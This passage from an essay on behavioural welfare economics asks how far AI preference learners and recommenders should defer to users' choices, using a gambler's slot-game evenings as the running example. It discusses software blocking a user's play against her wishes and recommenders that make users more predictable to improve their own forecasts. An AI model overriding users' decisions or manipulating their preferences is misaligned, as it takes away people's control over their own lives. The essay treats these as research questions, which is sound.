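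So the exception covers only part of compulsive play, and we do not know how much. Survey questions cover whether gamblers bet too much in general, not whether they wanted to stop while they were betting. Experience sampling could help, since a site could occasionally ask players during a session whether they want it to end. Some might say yes and carry on, which would be better evidence of conflict than anything they said the next day. But people absorbed in a game may dismiss the question.

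For people whose views alternate, an observer can still use Bernheim and Rangel's range. Suppose that at breakfast Ben would pay nothing for the evening's play, and at night he would pay €10. The range is so wide that his choices are almost no evidence of whether the play is good for him at €6. The observer can then justifiably give very little weight to his spins, but also little weight to his opinion at breakfast. Economists often side with the earlier, cooler judgment. Bernheim suspects this may reflect the values of successful workaholics, and notes that people rarely wish on their deathbeds that they had spent more time at the office.

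### Valuing opportunity

Sugden proposes that we stop measuring how well people's preferences are satisfied. Under his opportunity criterion, having more options is in a person's interest even if their choices are inconsistent. He compares this to choosing a pension at 30. You don't know whether at 75 you will want to take a cruise, pay for care or leave money to a home for stray dogs, but you can already see that a larger pension would be better. Sugden addresses this advice to citizens thinking about their own interests, not to a planner who wants to improve their lives.

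Under this criterion, adding a slot game to the things Ana can do with €6 is good for her even though her valuations are inconsistent, and banning it would take something away. But the criterion replaces the observer's question, whether a particular evening was worth €6, with a different one. It also leaves many comparisons open because, as Thoma notes, it ranks two sets of options only when one contains everything in the other and more. If a new law removes slot games and the tax savings pay for a cinema, the criterion for an individual cannot rank the old and new options. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim 2021) also argues that Sugden's approach has limitations. Sugden concedes one of them, that his criterion for a whole economy, as first stated, could only be met or not met and could not measure degrees of opportunity. He has since sketched an extension that would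 measure them.

A more serious difficulty is that people sometimes want fewer options, as Ben does when he excludes himself from a gambling site. The chance to exclude himself could count as an extra option, but he uses it to remove later options, so an observer cannot use the criterion to judge whether he has gained or lost.

The economists Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo add that people value a sense of agency, the feeling of being competent and in control of what they do. In an example based on theirs, a hypermarket opens near a small German town. Residents may wish they could stay away, because they fear how it will change their tastes, but find its prices and range impossible to resist. They have more options than before but may feel less in control. A betting app on a football supporter's phone could have the same effect.

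Sugden's first answer is that agency, like health, is one of the things people may pursue with the options they have, for example by taking a more interesting job at lower pay. He also thinks autonomy is the feeling of being in control of one's actions, and that it doesn't require people to approve of their own desires on reflection. People can have this feeling while choosing inconsistently. On this view, Ana doesn't lose autonomy just because suspense moves her more in the evening than at breakfast.

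That answer works well for Ana but not for Ben, who lacks the feeling of control that Sugden describes. Sugden admits that Dold and Rizzo have found two gaps. First, one person's new opportunities might change other people's tastes without their choosing it, as when betting becomes the normal way for a group of friends to follow a match. Second, he says his book had little to offer on self-control problems that people acknowledge, beyond "a perhaps too casual scepticism" about how common they are. The Americans who restricted their own social media use are evidence that such problems are common for some activities.

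### Which grounds need an inner rational agent

An observer can give a choice less weight without claiming to know what the person would have chosen instead, so the critique of purification is decisive against only some reasons for discounting.

| Reason for discounting | Does it need an inner rational agent? |
|---|---|
| The player is wrong about the odds or the cost, and would play less if she knew | No. The facts and her own wish to keep her money are enough |
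| The player repeatedly expects more enjoyment than she gets | No, if she would choose differently after seeing her own ratings |
| The player wants to stop while she is playing | No. She already has both desires |
| The player approves in the evening and regrets it in the morning | Yes, if the observer declares the morning view correct. No, if the observer leaves the value uncertain |
| The player knows the odds but gives a small chance extra weight | Yes |
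| The reward is unpredictable | Yes, unless the observer simply disapproves of gambling |

The first three reasons depend on facts about a particular player, and an observer has to collect evidence for each. The fourth supports a weaker conclusion than people usually draw. If Ana's only inconsistency is that she values her play at €5 at breakfast and €8 in the evening, the observer can stop treating €8 as its value but cannot replace it with €5.

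Observers sometimes still need a single figure, for instance to add up the benefits of a policy. Infante and colleagues do not object to this if economists are honest about what they are doing. A model of unemployment may need one home address for each worker, so someone has to pick one for people who have two. Nobody would call the chosen address the worker's true home. An economist could likewise enter €6.50 for Ana's evening, provided that nobody later used the figure to tell her she had been making a mistake.

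## How much an AI preference learner should defer to choices

An economist can stop after publishing a range of values for Ana's evening, but a preference learner usually has to act, because software that ranks games, films or posts must put something at the top of the screen. Ana's 600 spins are evidence of what the game is worth to her, and they also affect what the software shows her tomorrow.

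Behaviour alone cannot show whether people enjoy what they pursue or only feel drawn to it, so anyone who builds a preference learner must make assumptions about which choices, statements or feelings count. Several groups of computer scientists have expressed their assumptions as models.

### Potato chips and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely have guessed that the guest wanted more. A host who wants to please guests can therefore make them worse off by assuming that they want whatever they eat. The platform in the paper's model likewise has no profit motive and tries to make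 users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

Each user has two decision-makers. System 2 thinks ahead, and gets an average value v from each post or video until it has had enough. After each item, it wants to continue with probability q. System 1 only reacts to what is on the screen. With probability a, an item appeals to system 1, and the user moves on to the next item automatically. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to leave. Each item also takes time worth W elsewhere.

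On average, system 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items, and system 1 then keeps the user there for another a/(1 − a). It follows that

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + a/(1 − a)

Expected net value = v/(1 − q) − W · (expected session length)

Suppose each item that system 2 wants is worth 1.5, and the time it takes is worth 1.

| Chance that system 2 wants more (q) | Chance that an item hooks system 1 (a) | Expected items | Net value |
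|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 11 | +4 |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 14 | +1 |
| 0.90 | 0.9 | 19 | −4 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 21 | +9 |

The last two sessions are almost equally long, but one leaves the user 4 worse off and the other 9 better off. A platform that measures only session length would rate them about equally.

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and in the model it foresees what system 1 will do. As a platform makes its items more gripping, sessions grow longer until a visit is no longer worthwhile, and the user quits the app. But the Americans in the experiment with screen-time limits were partly unaware of their self-control problems, so real users like them might keep opening the app after visits stop being worthwhile.

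Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences. This is a problem in Ana's case because suspense may well be a fast reaction to what is on the screen, and their model gives such reactions no value unless system 2 values them too. They warn against assuming that everything that appeals to system 1 is bad for people, and note that the conflict between the systems varies from person to person. For example, some people cannot stop eating nuts, while others have no trouble stopping.

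### Enrichment and temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, avoid dividing the person in two. In their model, every item has an enrichment u, which is its real value to a particular user, and a temptation v, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the item with the highest choice score, and rates it afterwards according to a feedback score:

Choice score = λ_C · u + (1 − λ_C) · v

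Feedback score = λ_F · u + (1 − λ_F) · v

The important assumption is that λ_F is larger than λ_C, meaning people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. Suppose λ_C is 0.4 and λ_F is 0.8. A documentary with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2 has a choice score of 4.4 and a feedback score of 6.8. A quiz show with an enrichment of 4 and a temptation of 9 has a choice score of 7.0 and a feedback score of 5.0. The user watches the quiz show but would have rated the documentary higher. A system that learns only from choices will recommend more quiz shows.

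Recommending the documentary may not help, because the user can always do something else. One of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. If the alternative is scrolling through a feed with an enrichment of 1 and a choice score of 5.2, the user will scroll instead of watching the documentary. A drama with an enrichment of 6 and a temptation of 5 has a choice score of 5.4, so the user would choose it over scrolling. But if the alternative is revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 9 and a choice score of 4.8, the system should recommend nothing, because the user would watch the drama instead of revising.

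In simulations and on ratings from the film website MovieLens, this approach did better than systems that trusted choices completely and systems that recommended only the most enriching items. Anwar and colleagues say that enrichment can stand for stated preferences, long-term benefit or some other value. The model therefore has no inner selves, but its assumption about ratings plays a similar role. That assumption would fail for a gambler whose rating depends mostly on whether she won, or for someone who rates documentaries highly because he wants to be the kind of person who enjoys them.

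### More recent models

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a paper on Netflix, includes a model in which recommending a title makes people more likely to watch it without making it any better. Let b be the size of that push. When the system replaces a poor recommendation with the title that suits a viewer best, someone who would have watched the poorer title may switch and gain up to b, but someone who would have watched nothing may lose up to b by watching a title that is slightly worse for them than doing something else.

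In this model, all the extra viewing comes from people who are worse off for it, because the people who gain were going to watch something anyway. This result depends on assuming that the push itself has no value to viewers. A recommendation can save people time or give them evidence that a film is good, and then some of the new viewers would gain too.

Small actions also bias a learner because there are so many of them. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions, so systems trained on them learn what people react to and much less about what they want on reflection. A learner that counts every action equally will give Ana's behavior in front of the reels 600 times the weight of her decisions about how to spend the evening.

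In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) define a person's good as the benefit they experience from an outing minus the cost of getting there. Their system recommends an outing only if the probability that it leaves the person no worse off than staying at home meets a threshold α. Otherwise it recommends something safer or leaves the person to choose unaided. A second version recommends an outing only if it is likely to be nearly as good as the best one available. They tested both versions in a simulated city, where they could see what would have happened without the recommendation.

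They suggest that a threshold of one half lets through anything with a non-negative expected value. That is right if the possible gain and loss are equal, but Ana could gain €2 or lose €4. If there is a 60% chance that the game is worth €8 to her, it passes the one-half threshold even though she loses €0.40 on average. Her threshold would have to be two-thirds.

Each of these models depends on a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about every attempt to separate values from addictions, fads and social pressure in people's choices. They propose that AI systems represent values explicitly, including people's reasons for holding them, so that a system could distinguish a wish for friendship from a habit of scrolling. They acknowledge that these methods are still mostly theoretical.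 Someone would also have to decide what counts as a value, and a list that included friendship but left out excitement would be no fairer to Ana than a fixed discount.

### Showing an AI what you want, or telling it

If choices are unreliable, the obvious alternative is to ask people what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well this works for choices about risk. They analysed results from 267 American adults recruited online. Each participant first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Then, with those choices still on view, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices on their behalf. Finally, they made their own choices from 13 new pairs. The agents' choices could determine participants' bonuses, which gave them a reason to write good instructions.

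For each person, the researchers set up two agents using the language model Claude Opus 4.5. One saw the person's first 13 choices, and the other saw only the written instructions. The researchers then compared each agent's decisions with the person's own choices in the new pairs.

| What the agent knew | Share of later choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
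| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

An agent that had neither choices nor instructions was right 65% of the time. Choices raised this by nine percentage points and instructions by six. Two choices from the more difficult pairs were enough to match the instructions. Results with GPT-5.4 were similar.

The main problem seems to have been how participants wrote their instructions. These averaged 239 characters, while Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 and worked about as well as the choices. People were also bad at judging which agent would serve them better. When the two agents differed in accuracy, 56% of people delegated their decisions to the more accurate one, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

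The advantage of choices over instructions was larger for people whose choices departed from expected utility theory. One pair of options offered a sum for certain or a larger sum with an 80% chance. A related pair divided both probabilities by four, which should not change anyone's preference under the theory. Many people switch anyway, as in the puzzle about $500,000. Ellis and Huang counted up to four such effects per person. Among people with none, the two agents did about equally well. Each additional effect reduced accuracy by 4.1 points for the agent with instructions and by 2.6 points for the agent with choices, so for people with all four, the agent with choices was more accurate by about seven points.

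This supports deference, because the people a behavioural economist would be most tempted to correct were those whose own descriptions left out the most. Perhaps their preferences have more parts to explain. Someone who cares about certainty as well as money may choose accordingly every time without knowing how to say so. Ana's taste for suspense could be like this, and an agent that relied on a short note from her might miss it.

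The result may not carry over to compulsive use, because the experiment measured success by later choices. An agent that learned from a month of Ben's spins and was tested on the following month would do very well by predicting that he will play every night. An agent told "I want to stop" would do badly, though Ben might much prefer it. The lottery questions also involved no reels, sounds or long sessions, and people answered them all in about half an hour, presumably in much the same state of mind. Ellis and Huang themselves say that agents are harder to evaluate when users put too much weight on the present, since the users' true preferences may then be unclear.

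Researchers could test deference for someone like Ben by letting each agent run his evenings for a week and asking him every morning whether he wanted to keep that agent, though they would still have to decide whether to ask him again at night.

When an agent had both a person's written instructions and evidence of their behavior, and the two pointed to different choices, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT 49%. Ellis and Huang think this reflects how the companies trained the models. If so, how much an AI system favors what people say over what they do already depends partly on which company made it, and most users probably don't know that.

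### When it pays to limit Ana's play

Suppose Ana's phone software can block the game for an evening. Let p be the probability that the play is worth €8 to her, and 1 − p the probability that it is worth €2. She loses €6 on an average evening, so blocking the game makes her €2 worse off in the first case and €4 better off in the second. The expected gain from blocking is

4(1 − p) − 2p = 4 − 6p

This is positive if p is below two-thirds. If the two accounts are equally likely, blocking gains her €1 an evening on average.

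But overriding someone may be bad for them in itself. Ana may value deciding how to spend her evenings, even when they go badly. If overriding her does her harm equivalent to losing €1, the gain from blocking falls to 3 − 6p, which is positive only if p is below one-half.

| Probability that play is worth €8 | Gain from blocking | Gain if overriding her costs €1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +€2.80 | +€1.80 |
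| 0.5 | +€1.00 | €0.00 |
| 0.6 | +€0.40 | −€0.60 |
| 0.8 | −€0.80 | −€1.80 |

If overriding Ana costs c euros, blocking is better when p is below (4 − c)/6. At €4 the threshold reaches zero, so the software should leave her alone even if the play is certain to be worth only €2. People who think nobody should ever override Ana are in effect putting the cost at €4 or more, which is not absurd for an evening of slot games.

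The cost of overriding matters much less when the stakes are high. If we multiply Ana's gains and losses by 100 and leave the cost of overriding her at €1, the threshold returns to almost exactly two-thirds. Overriding a large decision is plausibly a greater insult than overriding a small one, but the insult would have to grow as fast as the losses to keep the threshold at one-half.

None of this changes the software's best estimate of the evening's value, which is 2 + 6p euros, or €5 when p is one-half. The software can use that figure without blocking anything. A learner could therefore discount Ana's spins heavily in its estimates and still defer to her completely in its actions.

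### Face value and fixed discounts

The simplest rule is for the software to take Ana's choices at face value, so it values the evening at €8 and keeps the game on her home screen. This rule doesn't replace her judgment with anyone else's, and the lottery experiment suggests that her choices may reflect things she couldn't explain. If the two accounts are equally likely, the rule costs her an average of €1 an evening compared with not playing, and some people would happily pay that for software that doesn't interfere.

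The strongest objection to deferring to choices is that the software influences the choices it learns from. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that a recommender can predict its users better by making them more predictable. Ana is easier to predict if she plays the same game every night than if she sometimes plays, sometimes reads and sometimes visits her sister. If the software keeps showing her the game and she gradually drops everything else, its predictions will improve, and a learner that takes choices at face value will treat this as evidence that it has learned her tastes.

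A fixed discount takes the same share off the value of everything people choose under variable reward. The learner rates the evening as bad for Ana only if the discount is above 25%, which reduces €8 to less than the €6 she pays. A fixed discount makes most sense for a new player about whom the software has no information. If the two accounts are equally common among players, the average value is €5, and a discount of 37.5% gives the right average. A fixed discount also treats everyone alike and requires no monitoring.

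However, a fixed discount never improves with evidence. After a year in which Ana has budgeted for every evening and been glad of nearly all of them, the software would still discount her evenings by 37.5%, and it would discount Ben's by the same amount while he was trying to quit. This rule most deserves the charge of paternalism, because nothing Ana does or says can change the discount.

### Evidence about one player

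The software could instead start with no discount and apply one only when it has evidence about Ana herself. Suppose p begins at one-half, and she tells the software each evening when she plans to stop. If she usually plays far past that time, and this is four times as likely when the play is worth €2 as when it is worth €8, p falls to 0.2 and blocking gains her €1.80 an evening after the €1 cost of overriding her. If she usually stops on time, and this is four times as likely when the play is worth €8, p rises to 0.8 and the software should leave her alone.

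The figure of four is a judgment about what playing longer than planned means. It could be wrong, since people also stay up too late reading good novels. Researchers could test it by checking whether people who play longer than planned are less often glad the next day that they played.

Privacy is a more serious problem. To apply this rule well, the software has to record when Ana plays, what she intended and how she felt about it afterwards. A gambling company could use those records to learn on which evenings she finds it hardest to stop. A designer would therefore need to keep the data from anyone who profits from her play, perhaps by storing it only on her phone. The rule also helps late, because Ben will already have had many of his evenings by the time the evidence against them is strong.

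### Asking Ana

Asking people what they want has advantages over watching what they choose. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that MovieLens users predicted their own reactions to films they had not yet seen more accurately than recommenders did. Étienne Brown argues that a recommender could hardly respect people's second-order desires without asking about them, and that it should also explain its recommendations.

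Ashton and Franklin call such desires meta-preferences. In their terms, Ana's play is a righteous pleasure and Ben's is a guilty one, though they add that having a guilty pleasure does not mean wanting to be rid of it. Many people are a little ashamed of their favourite songs but would be sorry to stop enjoying them. People can also have preferences about how their tastes develop, like the researcher who dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them.

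They suggest that a recommender tell people how a recommendation may change their tastes before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show people what it has inferred about them. If the software has inferred that a man likes 1970s musicals, he can confirm that or say he just watched two of them with his mother. This might also help people who find it hard to write instructions. The software could draft a description from Ana's choices, and she could correct it.

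Suppose p is one-half and Ana's answer to a question about the value of her evenings is right 80% of the time. If she says €8, p rises to 0.8, and she plays and gains €0.80 on average. If she says €2, p falls to 0.2, and she sets a limit that keeps her from playing. Averaged over the two answers, she is €0.40 an evening better off than if she never played, and €1.40 better off than if she always did. Since she sets the limit herself, we don't have to subtract anything for overriding her.

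Few bettors set limits when companies offer them, so this benefit depends on making limits easy to set and adjust. The answers are also less reliable than they look. *You Know What You Will Like* cites earlier findings that people rate the same film differently on different occasions, and that showing them a predicted rating pulls their own rating towards it. If the software shows Ana a draft that describes her as a careful player who enjoys suspense, she may agree partly because she has just read it. Ashton and Franklin also worry that a recommender that must obey people's meta-preferences could start changing those instead.

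The most important objection is that asking people favours the reflective self. Ana has to stop and think to answer a question, so her answer reflects her view when she is thinking about her play, not when she is absorbed in it. Asking her during a session does not solve this, because the question interrupts her absorption. If the pleasure of the game comes largely from not thinking, a survey will tend to underrate it.

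The choice of question has a similar effect. Ana will think about money if asked "Did you spend more than you meant to?" and about the fun if asked "Did you have a good evening?" Edelman and colleagues point out that one could ask people to make endlessly many comparisons, so whoever picks a few is already relying on some idea of what matters.

These are good reasons to treat Ana's answers as fallible evidence, but they give a learner little reason not to ask her. A learner that never asks favours her absorbed self instead, without giving her a chance to object.

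### Leaving her options open

A learner can also stay uncertain and avoid closing off anything Ana might value. It would treat both accounts of her evening as possible, stop promoting the game while p is below two-thirds, and leave it where she can find it. Uğurel and Yabe's system does something similar when it doesn't recommend an outing but still lets people go. This approach has some of the appeal of Sugden's opportunity criterion, though the learner still tries to estimate what is good for Ana.

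Leaving the game available also lets the software learn whether Ana was right to play, which it could never discover by blocking the game. Suppose p is one-half, and the software can find out from ten evenings of play followed by questions the next morning. Those evenings cost Ana €10 on average compared with blocking. The software can then advise her to play only if the play is worth €8. If she follows that advice, she gains an average of €1 an evening and recovers the €10 within another ten evenings. If overriding her costs €1 an evening, blocking is no better than letting her play, so learning costs her nothing.

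The objection to this rule is that uncertainty can become an excuse for doing nothing. If p has fallen to 0.2, each evening of play costs Ana €2.80 on average, or just over €1,000 a year if she plays every night. A company that earns money from her play would have an incentive to say it was still unsure. The phone also has to display something, and moving the game from the first screen to the third will change how much she plays, so there may be no arrangement that doesn't influence her choice.

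For stakes as small as Ana's, I think few approaches work better than asking and staying uncertain, because the losses are modest while the software learns. This approach is much less attractive for someone who could lose his savings in a night. A limit he set in advance would protect him better. If he has set none, a short delay on large deposits would give him time to reconsider without taking the decision away.

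### What developers tell their models

Chatbots are increasingly preference learners too, since many remember earlier conversations and use them to work out what people want. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how they want their models to behave, and both address paternalism directly.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions do not cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the five values is human agency, defined as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection covers how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people prefer.

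Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI as saying that models should not follow instructions only literally or aim for immediate approval. But OpenAI also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines people's agency and risks paternalism. In OpenAI's example, someone wants to send an angry email that they might later regret. The model can raise that possibility and help them think about it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

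Anthropic takes a similar position in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which tells Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants a software bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can say so but should then try to do it the user's way. The document also tells Claude to give weight to people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic.

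Both positions count against encouraging engagement that users would not endorse. A chatbot that kept people talking because they found it hard to stop would serve their immediate interests to the detriment of their long-term flourishing, and it would come close to pursuing immediate approval, which OpenAI rejects. But these documents describe what the companies intend, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match. They also don't apply to the software that ranks games on a gambling site.

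The two documents are less clear about what to do when a person's own wishes conflict. Suppose Ben tells a chatbot on Monday that he is trying to stop gambling, and on Friday night asks it to find him a new slot site. Under either document, the chatbot could reasonably remind him of what he said on Monday. If he still wants the site, the emphasis on users' own decisions suggests helping him, while the concern for his long-term interests suggests holding back. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case, because most people who send one are glad of a chance to reread it. Ben's case is harder because he has already had a chance to reflect and has changed his mind by Friday.
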